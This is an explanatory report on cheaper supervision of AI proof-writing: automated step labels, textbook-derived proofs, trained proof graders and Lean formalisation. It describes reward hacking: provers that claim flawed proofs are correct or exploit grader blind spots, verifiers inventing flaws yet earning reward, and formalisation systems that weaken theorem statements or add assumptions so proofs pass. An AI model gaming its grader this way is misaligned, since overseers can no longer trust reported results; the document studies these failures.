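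## Producing proof supervision with less human work

In the budget for 1,000 problems, labelling every step of 8,000 solutions cost about $400,000. Trainers can avoid most of that expense by estimating the labels by computer, taking proofs from textbooks, training a model to grade proofs, or stating the problems in Lean and using it to check the proofs.

### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

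Trainers can estimate step labels if they know the right answer to the problem. They cut a solution off after a given step and have a model, called the completer, finish it *N* times. If *M* of those endings reach the right answer, the estimate for that point in the solution is

```
M / N
```

Take the earlier problem about the age of Shawna's father, in which Shawna is three times as old as 3-year-old Aliya and the answer is 45. With 16 endings from each starting point, the results might look like this:

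| Starting point | Right endings | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 8 of 16 | 0.50 |
| "Shawna is 3 × 3 = 9" | 15 of 16 | 0.94 |
| "Shawna is 5 × 3 = 15" | 2 of 16 | 0.13 |

The last row shows the method's main bias. The step is wrong, but in two endings the completer went back to the question and corrected the error. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* that existing methods accepted a step if even one ending was right, so this one would pass. Their method instead divides the step's estimate by the estimate for the question alone and rejects the step if the ratio is 0.5 or less. Here the ratio is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25, so the step fails. They chose the threshold after comparing such ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps from PRM800K.

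The method can also reject good steps, because the completer may succeed less often after a correct but unusual step. If the completer never solves the problem from any starting point, the estimates are all zero and can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. True-or-false questions are also a problem, because a completer that guesses will be right half the time after any step, good or bad.

To train a scorer, it's enough to find the first mistake in each wrong solution, and binary search can do this quickly. If the first mistake in a ten-step solution is at step 7, the trainer tests the solution after step 5 (fine), step 8 (broken), step 6 (fine) and step 7 (broken). That takes four tests, whereas checking the steps in order would take seven. Math-Shepherd, a dataset from 2024, popularised completion-based labels, and OmegaPRM added binary search the same year.

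Sun, Du and colleagues made the search adaptive. It starts earlier in solutions to hard problems, where the first mistake tends to come sooner, and it generates fewer endings for easy problems. They compared three searches on the same 800 wrong solutions:

| Search | Steps tested | Endings generated | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
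| Adaptive binary | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

The adaptive search tests almost as many steps as ordinary binary search, so nearly all of its extra saving comes from generating fewer endings.

They used it to build Epic50k, a set of 50,000 labelled steps, in about 260 hours on four A100 processors:

```
4 × 260 hours                          =  1,040 processor-hours
1,040 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 50,000 labels  ≈  75 seconds per label
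```

Assuming an A100 rents for $2 an hour, a label costs about 4 cents. A person paid $20 an hour who needed a minute for each would cost 33 cents per label.

Scorers trained on the labels that took less human work did well on one test and less well on another. Sun, Du and colleagues trained the same small scorer separately on three datasets. They had each scorer choose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem, all written by Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They also tested each scorer on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which experts had marked the mistakes. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on flawed ones.

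| Training labels | Right answers chosen (%) | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (about 800,000 human labels) | 62.2 | 41.1 |
| Epic50k | 61.8 | 35.5 |
| Math-Shepherd | 55.8 | 26.6 |

Epic50k has a sixteenth as many labels as the human-labelled set, but was about as useful for picking right answers. The human labels were better for finding mistakes on every part of ProcessBench except school arithmetic. These results are to be expected, because Epic50k's labels record whether the right answer can still be reached, not whether the step is valid.

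### Taking proofs from textbooks

Completion needs an answer key, so it can't label attempts to prove a theorem. University textbooks, however, are full of proofs that somebody has already written. TOME-Math, the textbook collection that improved a 30-billion-parameter model's proofs and answers, came from 2,118 of them. Fang and colleagues used several language models to build it:

1. One model turns the scanned pages into text. Another reconstructs the table of contents, splits the book into chapters and sets the exercises aside.
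2. A model extracts each theorem, lemma or definition with its proof, and links the proof to the earlier results it relies on.
3. A model reads each proof and looks for steps that the author left out.
4. A model rewrites each missing step as a separate problem and proves it.

One example is the theorem in Reinhard Diestel's *Graph Theory* that any network has an even number of points with an odd number of connections. In his proof, Diestel notes only that the connection counts of all the points add up to an even number, because each connection has two ends. The TOME-Math record adds that even counts can't change whether the total is odd or even, so the odd counts must add up to an even number, which requires an even number of them.

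The printed proofs gave 205,861 records. For the missing steps, the models generated 918,235 candidates, of which Fang and colleagues kept 174,431, or 19%.

While designing the system, they estimated that extracting the theorems and proofs would cost about $7 per book with a mix of cheaper models, compared with $40 to $50 with a stronger one. At $7 per book, the whole collection would cost about $15,000. Writing 205,861 new proofs would cost about $4 million at $20 each, the price of a long written proof in the earlier budget.

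An automatic audit checked whether each record's content matched the source textbook, and 28.6% of records failed. A record that fails may still contain a valid proof, but its textbook source is no longer a reason to trust it. Fang and colleagues removed many records with broken formulas or incomplete proofs, but kept records from all the remaining quality tiers for training.

They also measured how often a model grader disagrees with experts. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the trained models' test solutions using a reference solution and played no part in filtering the collection. It reviewed each solution eight times and passed it only if no review found a substantive error. Mathematicians then judged 600 of the solutions without seeing the grader's verdicts.

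After adjusting for how they had picked the 600, Fang and colleagues estimate that 8.7% of the accepted solutions were wrong and 18.1% of the rejected ones were right. They call these the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, but those terms often mean the share of wrong solutions that are accepted and the share of right ones that are rejected. The grader accepted about 42% of all solutions, so by those definitions it accepted about 7% of the wrong solutions and rejected about 21% of the right ones.

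The strict rule accounts for many of the wrong rejections. Experts accepted 68.4% of the solutions in which exactly one of the eight reviews found an error. Passing all the solutions in this group would recover about half of the good ones that the grader rejected, but it would raise the share of wrong solutions among those accepted from 8.7% to about 12%. A trainer who rewards a model for accepted proofs may prefer to keep the strict rule, because the model will learn to repeat any errors that get through.

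### Models that grade proofs during training

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a trained grader provides the rewards for a model that writes proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Experts scored a sample as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader, called the verifier, learned to write an analysis of a proof and then give it a score. If it predicted *s′* and the experts had given *s*, its reward was

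```
1 − |s′ − s|
```

This reward does not depend on the analysis. A verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score could earn the full reward even if it invented the flaw it described. A prover that used that analysis to repair its proof would then be fixing the wrong thing.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts also score some of the analyses, and used those scores to train a second grading model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws described in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The meta-verifier's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the increase may reflect analyses that match what the meta-verifier rates highly without being better.

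The prover had a similar problem. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find a flaw. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

```
0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof)  +  0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)
```

The self-assessment earns full marks if it agrees with the verifier's score and the meta-verifier approves of its reasoning. The possible rewards then include these:

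| Proof | Prover's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the verifier accepts it | "Correct" | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed, and the verifier sees it | Admits the flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed, and the verifier sees it | "Correct" | 0 |
| Fatally flawed, but the verifier misses it | "Correct" | up to 1.00 |

The prover now gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, but only if the verifier can find the flaw. The last row shows how a prover can exploit the grader. A flawed proof that gets past the verifier can receive as much reward as a correct one, so training will also reinforce whatever makes flaws hard to spot. In QEDBench, for instance, model graders often gave credit for a persuasive structure.

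The verifier has to keep learning from the prover's latest proofs to keep up with it, and those proofs need labels. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling by running the verifier many times on each proof. When an analysis reported a flaw, the meta-verifier checked several times whether the flaw was real, and the majority of those checks decided. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof was labelled correct. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them.

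In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks. The procedure works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. But if the verifier misses a flaw in every analysis, however many it runs, the procedure labels the proof as correct and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

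The best evidence that the prover learned more than how to get high scores from its grader is that experts outside the training loop gave its final competition proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Those proofs took a lot of computing, because the search for each problem began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 analyses in all, and could continue for up to 16 rounds.

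A grader may be harder to fool if it knows what a good proof should contain. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 model-written competition proofs from 0 to 7, then gave model graders different amounts of help. These are the results for OpenAI's o3, in points:

| Given to the grader | Average error | Average overgrading |
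|---|---|---|
| Only the problem and the proof | 1.68 | 0.92 |
| A reference solution | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| A marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

A marking scheme alone helped all six tested graders more than a reference solution alone. A model wrote the marking schemes from existing solutions, and experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be good. *QED-Nano*, the small proof-writing model from 2026, also learned from grades based on a marking scheme. In both cases, part of the human work moved from reading the model's proofs to writing a solution the grader can use.

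Ma and colleagues also used their best grader to choose one proof out of 16. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for proofs chosen using the experts' scores and 2.48 for those chosen by a simple grader that only judged proofs right or wrong. But choosing from 16 proofs is a less demanding test of a grader than training, because the proof-writing model can't learn the grader's weaknesses.

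### What it costs to put mathematics into Lean

Lean can check a proof with some computing and no human time, and confident writing doesn't affect the result. But training a model this way first requires theorems stated in Lean, and most mathematics exists only in ordinary language. Translating it into a formal language, known as formalisation, used to take so much expert labour that only a few landmark projects produced complete formal proofs of major results.

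Language models have greatly reduced the human work needed to formalise mathematics. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in a week. Some runs wrote statements, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed the results before they were added to the shared code. The finished code has about 130,000 lines and covers all 340 theorems and definitions the researchers had chosen as targets.

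They estimate the cost at about $100,000, or $200 per page and $300 per target. They couldn't calculate it exactly because their logs didn't record how much text the model could reuse at a discount. Without any discount, the cost would have been $430,000. They estimate that a team of human experts would cost as much or more. At $50 an hour, $100,000 would pay for 2,000 hours of expert work, or four hours per page.

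The price should fall, because about half of the input went to runs that the researchers had to abandon after technical problems, and in other runs models tried to prove exercises that weren't part of the task. Gloeckle and colleagues expect the same method to become three to ten times cheaper, even without better models.

Research papers already seem cheaper to formalise than the textbook. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalised 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, totalling 411 pages, with about 2.2 billion tokens. They used 5.4 million tokens per page, compared with 167 million for the textbook. At the textbook project's average price per token, a paper would cost about $130. The comparison is only rough, because they used a different model, left the final tidying of the proofs out of their count, and had already built a library of background results.

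Other projects report their costs as subscription fees. In *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026), a system running on a $200 subscription proved all 32 problems in a random sample from the Putnam competition, at about $5 each. The problems already had Lean statements. *LeanFlow* (2026) reports that one month of a $200 subscription covered all its experiments with GPT-5.5. These fees are what the user pays, which may be much less than the cost of the computing.

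### Stating the theorem correctly

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is checking that they prove the right theorem, which requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

All the code generated for the 20 optimisation papers compiled, with no missing proofs. Four experts then compared every statement with the original paper, with two experts on each paper, and found 21 of the 494 statements (4.3%) unfaithful. These errors affected seven of the 20 papers.

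In one case, the paper states that a system's path converges in a strong sense if a certain function has the Kadec–Klee property. The Lean version assumed that the function had this property and concluded the same thing, so its proof was `id`, the function that returns its input. The Lean statement doesn't mention the path, yet the formalisation system's own check of the meaning had approved it.

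A system can also make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement. After repeated failures, the one that Bai and colleagues built may add an assumption. This is harmless when the assumption was already implicit in the paper. In one case, however, the added assumptions were key facts that the proof was supposed to derive.

Definitions are a bigger risk because many theorems can depend on one definition. The textbook takes five pages to define the Bender–Knuth involution, a procedure for rearranging tables of numbers. The project defined it separately in two places, and both definitions were wrong. The models proved the lemmas that happened to be true under the faulty definitions and left comments and counterexamples for those that were false, but they didn't trace the problem to the definitions.

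False lemmas can therefore serve as a warning, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues deliberately check for them. Before using a new definition, their system tries to prove well-known facts about it, and a failure suggests that the definition is wrong. The system also removes any comments that might reveal the intended meaning of the Lean code, has a model translate the code back into English, and compares the result with the original. A faulty definition can still pass a few such tests, as the Bender–Knuth lemmas show, so the researchers also had human experts review the results.

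Human review of formal statements can lag far behind the automated work. By July 2026, the project described in *EconCSLib* (2026) had produced 986,391 lines of Lean code for 24 papers in economics and computation. For some of the papers, the work done by the models and Lean was complete, but nobody had yet checked that the statements were right, which *EconCSLib* calls the "expensive" human part.

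A wrong statement does less harm in training than in research, where a mathematician may rely on the theorem. A model can still learn from a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Trivial statements like the Kadec–Klee one teach it very little, and false ones waste computing because no proof exists, but training can tolerate a few of either.

### The work that remains, and other subjects

Each substitute still depends on something that people provide, and this limits where else it could work.

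| Substitute | What people still provide | Where else it could work |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution | The right answer to each problem | Subjects with short answers that are hard to guess, such as physics exercises |
| Textbook extraction | The books, and checks on the extracted records | Subjects whose textbooks set out complete arguments |
| A trained grader | Expert scores to begin with, and later spot checks | Subjects in which experts agree on what counts as a flaw |
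| Lean | A careful reading of statements and definitions | Software, and other subjects with exact specifications |

The last column is mostly conjecture, because nearly all the savings reported so far are in mathematics. Sun, Du and colleagues tested their labels only on mathematics problems and leave open whether the method works for common-sense or logical reasoning. A medical question with two possible treatments would have the same weakness as a true-or-false puzzle, since a completer could often reach the right treatment even after a bad step.

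Trained graders may carry over to other fields more easily, because their scores don't depend on an answer key. But the automatic labelling in *DeepSeekMath-V2* relies on flaws being easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. That holds in mathematics, where a step either follows or it doesn't, but two good lawyers can disagree about whether a gap in an argument matters, and running the meta-verifier more often would not settle the question.

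Formal checking already works for some software, such as the compression library zlib, but someone still has to write down what the program should do. Nobody has a complete set of premises and rules to give Lean for a hiring decision or a medical diagnosis, so someone would have to write one before there could be any savings in human work.
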